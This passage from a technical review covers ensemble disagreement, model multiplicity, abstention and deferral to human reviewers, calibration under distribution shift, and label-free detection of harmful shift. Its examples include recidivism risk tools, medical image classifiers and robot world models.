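In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They used records of 17,542 releases to build new models that predict whether a person will return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Each model is a scoring sheet that adds up whole-number points for up to 43 features, such as age at first offence, and predicts reoffending if the total passes a threshold.

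They ran the search for good models from ten starting points. They kept only models with training error within one percentage point of the best model from the same starting point and with similarly small differences in error rates between groups. This left 78 models, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and the average self-consistency score was 0.91. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. The points the models assigned to the same feature varied considerably, so the models were not near copies of each other.

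Singh and Castillo also prove that, for a large set of models with an average error rate of e, the minimum average self-consistency is about 1 − 2e(1 − e). This minimum occurs when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For 78 models that each misclassify about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of similar models in the study, it is about 0.54. Models with this error rate could therefore have disagreed far more than Singh and Castillo observed.

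Singh and Castillo suggest that their results may differ from those for COMPAS because their models had to meet extra requirements, such as a rule that a worse record could never lower a person's score. Another possible reason is that they trained all their models on the same data, while Cooper and colleagues drew a new sample for each model. The 0.91 therefore doesn't include the variation that a different set of past prisoners would have caused.

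The high agreement also means that the models made many of the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo's proposed remedy, the lowest-risk policy, gives each person the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, so it predicts reoffending only when all 78 models do. It still predicted reoffending for 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend. All 78 models were wrong about these people, who made up about a fifth of everyone in the test. When all 78 models predicted that someone would reoffend, they were right only about half the time.

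Some of these false alarms follow from the training objective, which gave equal weight to the error rates for people who reoffended and people who did not, although only 29% of those in the test reoffended. But someone who saw 78 models agree would probably expect them to be right more than half the time.

The policy follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with single models built without the search for smaller group differences, it reduced false alarms from 43.0% to 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%. Within the pool, the policy had higher balanced accuracy than combining the models or choosing one at random for each person.

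Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. The existing RisCanvi model classified 71.5% of people in the test correctly, and the lowest-risk policy 71.2%. But RisCanvi missed 84.3% of reoffenders. It reached its accuracy mainly by predicting that nearly everyone would stay out of prison.

### Fifty networks for each medical task

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of image and four network designs. The 50 networks in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of test images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

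Whether the networks were "equally valid" depends on the statistical test. On one breast ultrasound dataset, their accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points, but Lockfisch and colleagues counted them as indistinguishable because their confidence intervals overlapped on a test set of only 156 images. They acknowledge that this method can miss real differences. McNemar's test, which compares models image by image, found more of them. For one design on abdominal CT scans, it found a significant difference between the best network and 88% of the others. Some of the disagreement was therefore between better and worse networks. A developer might still have struggled to pick the better ones in advance, because accuracy on the validation images was a poor guide to accuracy on the test images.

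Lockfisch and colleagues then built ensembles that answer only when all their members agree and otherwise pass the image to a doctor. To measure stability, they drew two separate ensembles of ten and checked how often the second gave the same answer as the first. They did the same with pairs of single networks. These are the results for ResNet50, a common design for image classifiers:

| Images | Same answer, single networks | Same answer, ensembles of ten |
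|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Retinal scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0% | 87.9% |

On the CT scans, the share of answers that a second system did not confirm fell from 4.1% to 2.5%. The ensemble figures are conservative, because an image doesn't count as stable if the second ensemble abstains on it. This rule probably explains the fall for breast ultrasound, where disagreement was common and ensembles of ten would often abstain.

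More accurate networks also disagreed less. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced one network with a version that had nearly four times as many parameters. On retinal scans, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 points. On breast ultrasound, the gains were 4.4 and 12.8 points. On the other three kinds of image, the larger network was hardly more accurate, and agreement barely changed.

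Neither approach worked on the chest X-rays, where the networks agreed on many wrong answers. Each network was wrong on about 17% of findings, but two networks disagreed on only about 3%. When two networks disagree on a yes-or-no finding, exactly one is wrong, so disagreements account for only about 1.5 points of each network's error rate. In the remaining 15.5 points, or roughly nine in ten errors, both networks make the same mistake. An ensemble that abstains only when its members disagree will still give most of these wrong answers.

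### When to abstain

A system can decide when to abstain by requiring unanimity or by comparing expected losses. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and sending a case to a person has a loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when p is below 1 − c. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses this rule to analyse abstention with a fixed loss. If c is 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

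The rule requires the real probability of being right, so an overconfident system will answer too often. Agreement among members cannot replace that probability, as the Catalan models show. The rule also assumes all errors are equally serious. If missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, the two errors need different penalties.

*Comparison of the Bayesian and Randomised Decision Tree Ensembles* (Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues, 2005) evaluated ensembles with a similar threshold, counting a result as confident if at least 99% of the members agreed. It sorted results into "confident and correct", "confident but incorrect" and "uncertain". This "uncertainty envelope" is an early form of the outcome breakdown, but it accepts near-unanimity and doesn't separate uncertain results into right and wrong.

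Schetinin, Partridge and colleagues compared two ways of building an ensemble of decision trees. The randomised method grows 200 trees, choosing each split at random from the 20 best options. The Bayesian method samples many trees, favouring those more probable given the training data. The table combines their results on a diabetes dataset with results on artificial data from a companion paper, *Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*.

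| Data | Ensemble | Accuracy | Confident, correct | Uncertain | Confident, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Randomised | 87.1% | 78.9% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Artificial | Bayesian | 87.2% | 63.3% | 34.4% | 2.3% |
| Diabetes | Randomised | 80.2% | 66.7% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| Diabetes | Bayesian | 79.7% | 33.5% | 62.1% | 4.4% |

The two methods were about equally accurate, but the randomised ensemble made more than four times as many confident errors on each dataset. On the artificial data, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 9.3% of the time because the classes overlap, and the randomised ensemble made confident errors more often than that.

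However, the figures for the randomised ensemble are very uncertain. On the diabetes data, its figure of 18.7% has an interval of plus or minus 19.6 percentage points, because the results varied greatly between the five ways of dividing the data.

The Bayesian ensemble also had an advantage because it was confident less often. On the artificial data, it was confident about 65.6% of cases and wrong on 3.5% of those. The randomised ensemble was confident about 90.2% and wrong on 12.5% of those. If the Bayesian ensemble had also answered enough randomly chosen uncertain cases to reach 90.2%, its error rate would have been about 10.9%, still lower than the randomised ensemble's but by much less.

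### Error-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers. An error-coverage (or risk-coverage) curve lets readers compare systems at the same coverage. Cases are ranked from most to least trusted, for example by the ensemble's confidence. The curve then plots the error rate among the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on up to 100%, where it equals the ordinary error rate. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better.

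Systems A, B and C from the first example all have 80% accuracy, but their curves are very different. Here the unanimous cases come first, then the split cases, with the order within each group chosen at random:

| System | Error at 60% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 100% coverage | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.200 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.021 |
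| C | 0% | 12.5% | 20% | 0.047 |

System A's curve is flat because its members never disagree, so their votes can't rank its cases.

The area includes every level of coverage, even those nobody would use. A hospital that can review only 5% of its scans should compare systems at 95% coverage.

### Two forests and a diabetes survey

When two models agree on most cases, sending only their disagreements to a person can leave few cases to review. McFadden (2025), in *Competence Measure Enhanced Ensemble Learning Voting Schemes*, trained two random forests to predict diabetes from a US health survey, each on a different sample of people and a different set of questions. The forests agreed on 72,070 of 76,411 test cases (94.3%) and were more accurate on those cases than overall. A person reviewing every disagreement would review 5.7% of cases.

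Agreement was high partly because diabetes is uncommon. About 84% of the people surveyed reported no diabetes, so a forest can often be right by predicting "no diabetes". Two classifiers that each independently predicted "no diabetes" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases, even if neither had any skill.

McFadden settled the disagreements automatically instead of sending them to a person. Each forest received a competence score for each case, which estimates whether the case is similar enough to the forest's training data for its prediction to be reliable. If only one forest passed its threshold, McFadden used that forest's answer. Otherwise, he used the answer from the more confident forest. This produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than always using the more confident forest's answer. Any such method can change accuracy by at most 5.7 points, because it doesn't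 change answers the forests agree on, even when they are wrong.

### Ensemble margin and local variability

A vote count shows the same agreement among three members that each give "yes" a probability of 0.51 as among three that each give 0.99, although a small change could reverse the first result. Some earlier measures of consistency use probabilities instead. According to Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, one of these can give a low score to a stable "no" because it measures confidence in a particular class instead of distance from the decision boundary.

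In September 2026 they proposed a score for yes-or-no tasks, equal to the ensemble margin minus the local prediction variability. The ensemble margin is the distance between the members' average probability and 0.5. Local prediction variability is how much the members' probabilities change, on average, when the input changes slightly. The system sends a case to a person when the score is below a threshold.

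For example, suppose three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8 and the margin is 0.3. If small changes to the input move the probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. If they move them by 0.25, the score is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would answer the first case and send the second to a person, even though the members' votes and original probabilities are the same in both.

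Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on language models that they had fine-tuned for specific tasks. For each task, they made 100 versions with error rates within three points of the best, and drew ensembles of various sizes from them. One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At the chosen threshold, a single model failed to send about 40% of its errors to a person. Ensembles of three missed about 25%, and the full set of 100 missed about 15%. Ensembles of ten achieved most of this improvement.

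People may have to review a large share of cases. The researchers chose the highest threshold that kept the share of cases sent to a person no more than 15 percentage points above the ensemble's error rate. On the sentence task, the full ensemble was wrong about 17% of the time, so the rule allowed it to send almost a third of cases for review.

Their score tracked disagreement among the 100 models better than the earlier measures did. This doesn't show that it would catch more errors than ordinary confidence for the same amount of reviewing. It also can't catch a confident error that all the members share. If every member gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 and small changes don't affect this, the score is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, even if the right answer is "yes".

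### Learning when to reject

The methods so far use a fixed formula to decide which cases to hold back. In 2026, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, trained a small network to make that decision for ensembles of three or five medical image classifiers. The network learned to predict each ensemble's errors on labelled images that the ensemble had not seen in training, using two numbers, one for confidence and one for disagreement. DEGRE rejects an image when the predicted chance of error is above a threshold, which users set by giving a target accuracy and rejection rate.

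Across twelve datasets, the reported area under the error-coverage curve was 68% smaller on average than with the standard method of rejecting the least confident predictions.

The gain is less clearly due to disagreement. DEGRE measures disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction, or total uncertainty, which doesn't separate disagreement between members from doubt that they share. In a yes-or-no task, this entropy depends only on the ensemble's confidence, so it adds no information beyond that confidence.

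The learned score can still improve the ranking in such tasks if errors don't become steadily more common as confidence falls. On a dataset for detecting bleeding in head CT scans, the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five members. But the reported rejection rates for that dataset are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that the test set had about 30 images. A change in how two or three errors were ranked could therefore account for the whole drop.

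A much smaller area also doesn't guarantee a large gain at the threshold in use. On another dataset of brain haemorrhages, DEGRE with five members reduced the area from 0.0221 to 0.0043. At the chosen thresholds, it rejected 7.4% of the images and was right on 95.4% of the rest, while the standard method rejected 4.6% and was right on 94.8%. DEGRE missed both its targets of 99% accuracy and 5% rejection. Nguyen Hong and colleagues warn that the small network depends on good validation data and that distribution shift can make it less reliable.

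### Who bears the cost

Choosing one of several equally accurate models changes which patients get a wrong answer, but not the expected number of them.

People disagree about whether that is unfair to the patients. Lockfisch and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Variation can help, because people poorly served by one system may get a different answer from another. Lockfisch and colleagues reply that patients have such a right in medicine, where they are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence.

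Sending unstable cases to a doctor makes the decisions depend less on the choice of model, but it improves accuracy only if the doctor does better on those cases than the ensemble. In the 2005 diabetes results, the Bayesian ensemble was uncertain about 62.1% of cases, yet its most likely answer was right on 74% of them, so a doctor who was right less often on those cases would lower overall accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reviewer is always right.

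Some ensembles defer so often that they are of little use. On a dataset of sonar signals, Schetinin and colleagues' Bayesian ensemble was right 81.4% of the time but uncertain about 97.8% of cases, which is why it made no confident errors.

The lowest-risk policy settles every disagreement between models in the same direction, so none needs review. This makes sense when one kind of error is clearly worse than the other. In cancer screening, it would mean referring a patient if any model found signs of a tumour, which would miss fewer cancers but send more healthy people for tests.

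Deferral can also affect some groups more than others. On the income data, men's predictions were less self-consistent than women's, so a single self-consistency threshold would send a larger share of men's cases for human review. If reviews are slow, those men would wait longer for a decision, even if the system's error rates were the same for both groups.

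## Neural network ensembles on corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers often receive inputs unlike their training data, such as blurred photographs, scans from a new machine or objects that belong to none of their classes. An ensemble can help users detect these inputs only if its members disagree on them more than on familiar ones.

This is to be expected because training pushes every network towards the right answers on the training data, but nothing makes the networks agree on other inputs. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an online explainer, uses the example of a digit classifier that labels a shoe as a 2 with complete confidence. Suppose three networks are given the shoe, and one gives "2" a probability of 0.98, another gives "7" 0.96 and the third gives "3" 0.97. Their average gives no digit much more than 0.33, which is a clear sign that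 the prediction is unreliable. But if all three networks give "2" a similarly high probability, their average does too.

The three networks form a deep ensemble if they are copies of one design, trained separately with different random starting weights and training batches but no other differences, and the system averages their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using such ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Researchers had already used them to improve accuracy.

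### Tests with graded corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared up to seven methods on corrupted test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

The methods included a single ordinary network, a deep ensemble of ten networks, temperature scaling and dropout. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on uncorrupted images. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. The other three methods replaced fixed weights with probability distributions or added randomness only to the last layer.

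One of their measures was expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half the images and right on 80% of them, and 60% confident on the other half and right on 60% of them. Its calibration error is 5 percentage points.

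Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew more severe. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. This table gives calibration error in percentage points, at the quartiles of the 80 combinations of corruption type and severity:

| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
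| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's calibration error is no lower than dropout's at the lower quartile or the median, but in the worst conditions dropout's error is more than 50% higher than the ensemble's. Temperature scaling does better than the ensemble at the lower quartile but much worse at the upper quartile, because its constant is chosen on clean images and doesn't suit badly corrupted ones.

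For each severity, Ovadia and colleagues plotted the median, quartiles and extremes across the 16 corruption types. This is more informative than a mean because different corruptions at the same severity can reduce performance by very different amounts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on satellite and aerial images in which average accuracy at level 3 was 66% with motion blur, 34% with artificial cloud and 15% with sensor noise. The mean of the three, 38%, is far from the accuracy with either blur or noise.

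When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input values in a dataset of online advertisements, the ensemble's median calibration error was 10.0 points, higher than the 9.7 for a single network and 8.5 for dropout. In another test, classifiers of bacterial DNA were tested on a mixture of known and unknown types of bacteria. Ensembles did best, but their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

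All these figures describe the ensemble's averaged prediction, so they don't show whether a drop in confidence comes from disagreement among the members or from lower confidence in each one.

### More disagreement, or less confident members?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), did separate them. They used a relative of the entropy decomposition that measures the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ p(c)², summed over the classes c. With this measure,

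uncertainty of the averaged prediction = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For example, suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the disagreement is 0.08.

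Abe and colleagues tested thirteen ensembles of five networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images. As expected, members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images. But on familiar and unfamiliar images about which the members were equally unsure, they disagreed by almost the same amount. Any difference was either a few percentage points or statistically insignificant.

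Disagreement therefore rose because each member was unsure about more of the unfamiliar images. Confident predictions from different members conflicted about as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, contrary to what the shoe example would suggest. An alarm based on disagreement could still work on such images, because total disagreement rises, but it would add little to an alarm based on the members' own uncertainty. All the test images belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the result may not apply to objects outside those classes.

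### Ensembles against larger single networks

Abe and colleagues also tested whether one larger network could match an ensemble. They compared four copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with a single wider network that performed equally well. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Both scored about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on the new photographs.

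The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 across the familiar images. Measuring both improvements from the same baseline creates some correlation automatically, but 0.81 was about as high as the researchers would expect between two ensembles that perform equally well.

They then looked at a much larger collection of networks, 137 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. So an ensemble kept no more of its accuracy under distribution shift than a single network that was equally accurate on familiar images.

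Ovadia and colleagues had instead concluded that the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. When they doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in their single networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved at medium to high severity.

The two results are compatible because the ensembles were compared with different kinds of single network. Ovadia and colleagues enlarged a network by a fixed amount, which may not have been enough to match the ensemble, while Abe and colleagues chose single networks that did match it. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network isn't always straightforward and that ensembling reliably improves performance. They object to assuming that an ensemble protects against shift more than its accuracy on familiar data would predict.

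Theoretical results in a simplified setting are consistent with this. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study random-feature regressors, models that are easier to analyse than full neural networks. They prove that when each member has more than enough parameters to fit its training data, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

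Larger ensemble members may also disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of simple networks of various widths on handwritten digits. As width increased, accuracy stayed stable but disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over members, but notes that other explanations are possible.

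Wider networks disagreed less, but their ensembles were slightly better at picking out unfamiliar images, in this case separating pictures of clothing from digits, because this task depends on the order of the scores and not their size. But someone who chose an alarm threshold for narrow networks and then switched to wider ones could miss inputs that the old ensemble would have flagged.

### Encouraging members to differ

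If an ensemble's members agree too much, developers could try to train them to differ. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* on 574 ensembles, most with four members. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions, and tried four versions of that term.

Rewarding differences improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising differences harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ones did as well as before or better.

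Making ensemble members differ can hurt large networks because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the right label a probability of 0.99. They can differ noticeably only if at least one of them lowers that probability. If one falls to 0.60, the average drops to 0.89, and pushing the members further apart could change the answer. Small networks make more mistakes and are less often confident, so they can gain more from members whose errors differ.

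This is a problem because training also makes members differ where they would otherwise be right. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the reward had led to the most disagreement, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. A system that uses disagreement as a warning would raise more false alarms on such images.

Their explanation also predicts a different result for ensembles that estimate a quantity, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Large networks trained for such tasks did benefit from the reward.

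Developers can also get diversity by combining different network designs, without a special training objective. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,400 such ensembles from existing networks. When average member performance was equal, mixed designs did slightly better than copies of one design. Choosing better members helped much more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions. Among random forests, though, the most diverse ensembles performed best.

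These experiments mainly measured the quality of the ensembles' predictions. They do not settle whether training an ensemble's members to differ from one another might be worth some loss of accuracy if their disagreement then indicates errors more reliably.

### Pretrained models

Developers now usually start from a large pretrained model and adapt it to their task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that ensemble members adapted from the same pretrained model tend to converge on similar solutions, and that running several large models can be prohibitively expensive.

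Lehmann and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the ensemble members share almost everything. They took 16 image encoders (15 of them pretrained), which convert an image into a list of numbers called features, and left them unchanged. For each encoder, they trained five linear classifiers on its features from different random starts and averaged the classifiers' probabilities.

These ensembles helped only partly under moderate cloud and did not always help under heavy cloud. For one encoder, Prithvi, averaging reduced calibration error by 0.9 points at severity 1 and 2.6 points at severity 3, but increased it by 2.7 points at severity 5. A linear classifier of this kind has essentially one best solution for a given set of features, so the five members probably differed very little. Any feature that cloud distorted would also have caused errors in all five.

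The underlying classifiers' average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 15% under the heaviest cloud, while their confidence fell much less. Withholding the least confident 10% of a single classifier's answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew.

Results from real-world shifts are more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks in which the test images differed from the training images in, for example, scanner, location or laboratory staining method. Each ensemble combined three classifiers drawn at random from a set with different designs or pretrained starting points. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every calibration method tested, and ensembles of pretrained models were the best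 calibrated.

Two differences could explain the contrast with the satellite results. The ensemble members in Roschewitz and colleagues' study did not all depend on one unchanged encoder, and the shifts in their inputs were probably milder than complete cloud cover.

They also found that applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it after averaging often gave better calibration on familiar data. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident, as described earlier. This underconfidence worsens calibration on familiar data but partly offsets the overconfidence that shift tends to cause.

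Both studies measured the calibration of averaged predictions. They don't show whether the members of these ensembles disagreed more as the shift increased.

### World models on a slippery floor

Unlike corruption, some changes in the world leave each input looking normal, as when a floor becomes slippery. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested ensembles of world models under such changes. A world model predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action, so a robot can plan by comparing predicted outcomes. Several planning methods use disagreement between world models as a reason to avoid or cut short a simulated sequence of actions.

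Khan and Šiljak used a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. An unchanged pretrained encoder converted each video frame into features. A predictor used the features of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the planned action to predict the features of the next frame. They trained three such predictors, which shared the encoder, and measured disagreement as the spread of the three predictions. They also trained a separate small network to convert predicted features into a block position, to measure errors in pixels.

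They ran 200 pairs of simulations with the same starting state and actions, changing the physics partway through one of each pair. The table gives the effect of each change on predictions one step ahead, as a ratio to the unchanged simulation:

| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.07 |
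| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | ×11.2 | ×1.00 |

On the slippery floor, error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal simulations went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor simulations. The largest rise in disagreement, 13%, came from a change in lighting that didn't affect the physics.

The ensemble members' disagreement was still informative under normal conditions. Its rank correlation with error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, so it identified hard cases fairly well. The correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead, which is a problem for planners that rely on long predicted sequences.

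When a robot plans, the predictors receive a starting frame and a list of actions, then build on their own predictions. If the floor becomes slippery later, these inputs stay the same. Each predictor therefore gives the same output as before, so their disagreement cannot change, no matter how many predictors there are or how much they differ. The same applies to the shove at the moment it happens.

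When the predictors receive new frames at every step, those frames do contain evidence of the change. A separate classifier could distinguish slippery from normal simulations using the same three frames the predictors received. Given one simulation of each kind, it would score the slippery one higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the predictors barely used this information.

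Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of how the block was moving. Prediction error changed by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor, where that motion was the missing information. Substituting earlier frames from a different simulation raised error by 6% to 65%, so the predictors did use the frames' content.

Training did little to make the ensemble members learn about motion. Friction never varied, and the block moved only when the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Khan and Šiljak expect that new members with different random initialisations would also fail to learn about motion, though they did not test a more diverse ensemble. They suggest using predictors that infer the physics from recent experience.

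A robot can also compare each prediction with what happens next. On the slippery floor, the gap between the two doubled. The robot can measure this gap only after acting, so it can't use it to rule out a bad plan in advance, but it can use it to stop following one.

The study covers one simulated task and an ensemble of three predictors, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the original model. Longer training could change how often the alarm goes off. The explanation is less likely to depend on training length, because the original, fully trained predictor also ignored the block's motion.

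### What to report at each level of shift

A test of an ensemble under shift should give accuracy, calibration and disagreement at every severity, with disagreement on right and wrong answers reported separately. These figures are for an invented ensemble:

| Corruption | Accuracy | Average confidence | Members split, when right | Members split, when wrong | Members split, overall | Unanimous and wrong |
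|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | 70% | 80% | 8% | 30% | 14.6% | 21% |
| Severe | 50% | 75% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 42.5% |

Unlike expected calibration error, average confidence minus accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Here the ensemble's overconfidence rises from 1 point to 25 points.

Overall disagreement is nearly the same under severe corruption as under none, but unanimous errors are seven times as common. As the separate columns show, errors have become more frequent, which raises disagreement, but the members now make more of the same errors, which lowers it. If the split rates had stayed at 5% and 40% while accuracy fell to 50%, overall disagreement would have risen to 22.5%, and the ensemble would have been as good at flagging its errors as before.

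The results should also show how much performance varies across types of corruption, and include a single network of similar accuracy for comparison. For a system that acts on its predictions, such as a robot, at least one test should change the effects of an action without changing how the scene looks. Objects from outside the known classes should be reported separately, because every answer the ensemble can give for them is wrong. The useful measure for them is how often all the members give the same answer.

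Measuring split rates on wrong answers precisely takes a large test set, especially when corruption is mild and errors are few. With 1,000 images and 90% accuracy, there are about 100 errors, so a split rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

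## Hospital monitoring: disagreement as an alarm when no labels are available

A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days can't check a prediction until the 14 days have passed. In other settings the right answers, or labels, take years to arrive, require a specialist's time or never arrive. Meanwhile the data keep changing, for example when a laboratory buys a new machine or a nearby clinic closes and its older patients go elsewhere.

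Many of these changes leave the model as accurate as before, so a hospital that raised an alarm whenever new inputs differed from old ones would get many false alarms. Disagreement between models might show which changes make the model less accurate, and the hospital can compute it without labels.

Most work on this idea assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input doesn't, as when a hospital admits more 90-year-olds. If a new drug halved the death rate among patients with the same test results, the right answers would change, but the inputs alone wouldn't show it. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) states that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that unlabelled data can reveal.

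### Detectron: training models to disagree

Ordinary ensemble members often make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, instead trains new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one on the new inputs. If the training data determine the answers to those inputs, a classifier can't disagree without also getting familiar inputs wrong. So if one disagrees and still gets familiar inputs right, the training data don't determine those answers, and the deployed model may have got them wrong.

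The test has six steps:

1. Collect a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs, say 20.
2. Train a classifier to give the right answers on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new inputs. Each new input has a weight of 1/21, so contradicting the deployed model on all 20 counts for less than getting one more training item right.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the new classifier disagreed and train another on the rest, up to a total of five classifiers.
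4. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagreed with the deployed model.
5. Do the same for 100 batches of familiar inputs that the deployed model did not see in training. The hospital can do this in advance.
6. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than the rate on 95% of the familiar batches.

Disagreement on a new batch must be compared with disagreement on familiar batches, because a flexible network can learn to disagree with almost any prediction. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained for too long, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both familiar and new images. They therefore stop training early if accuracy on familiar data drops by more than 5%.

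They tested Detectron on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One replaced CIFAR-10 photographs with newly collected ones. Another moved a tumour detector for lymph-node slides to a hospital that had not supplied training data. The third applied a heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar batches:

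| Method | Photographs, 10 inputs | Photographs, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 | Heart patients, 10 | Heart patients, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

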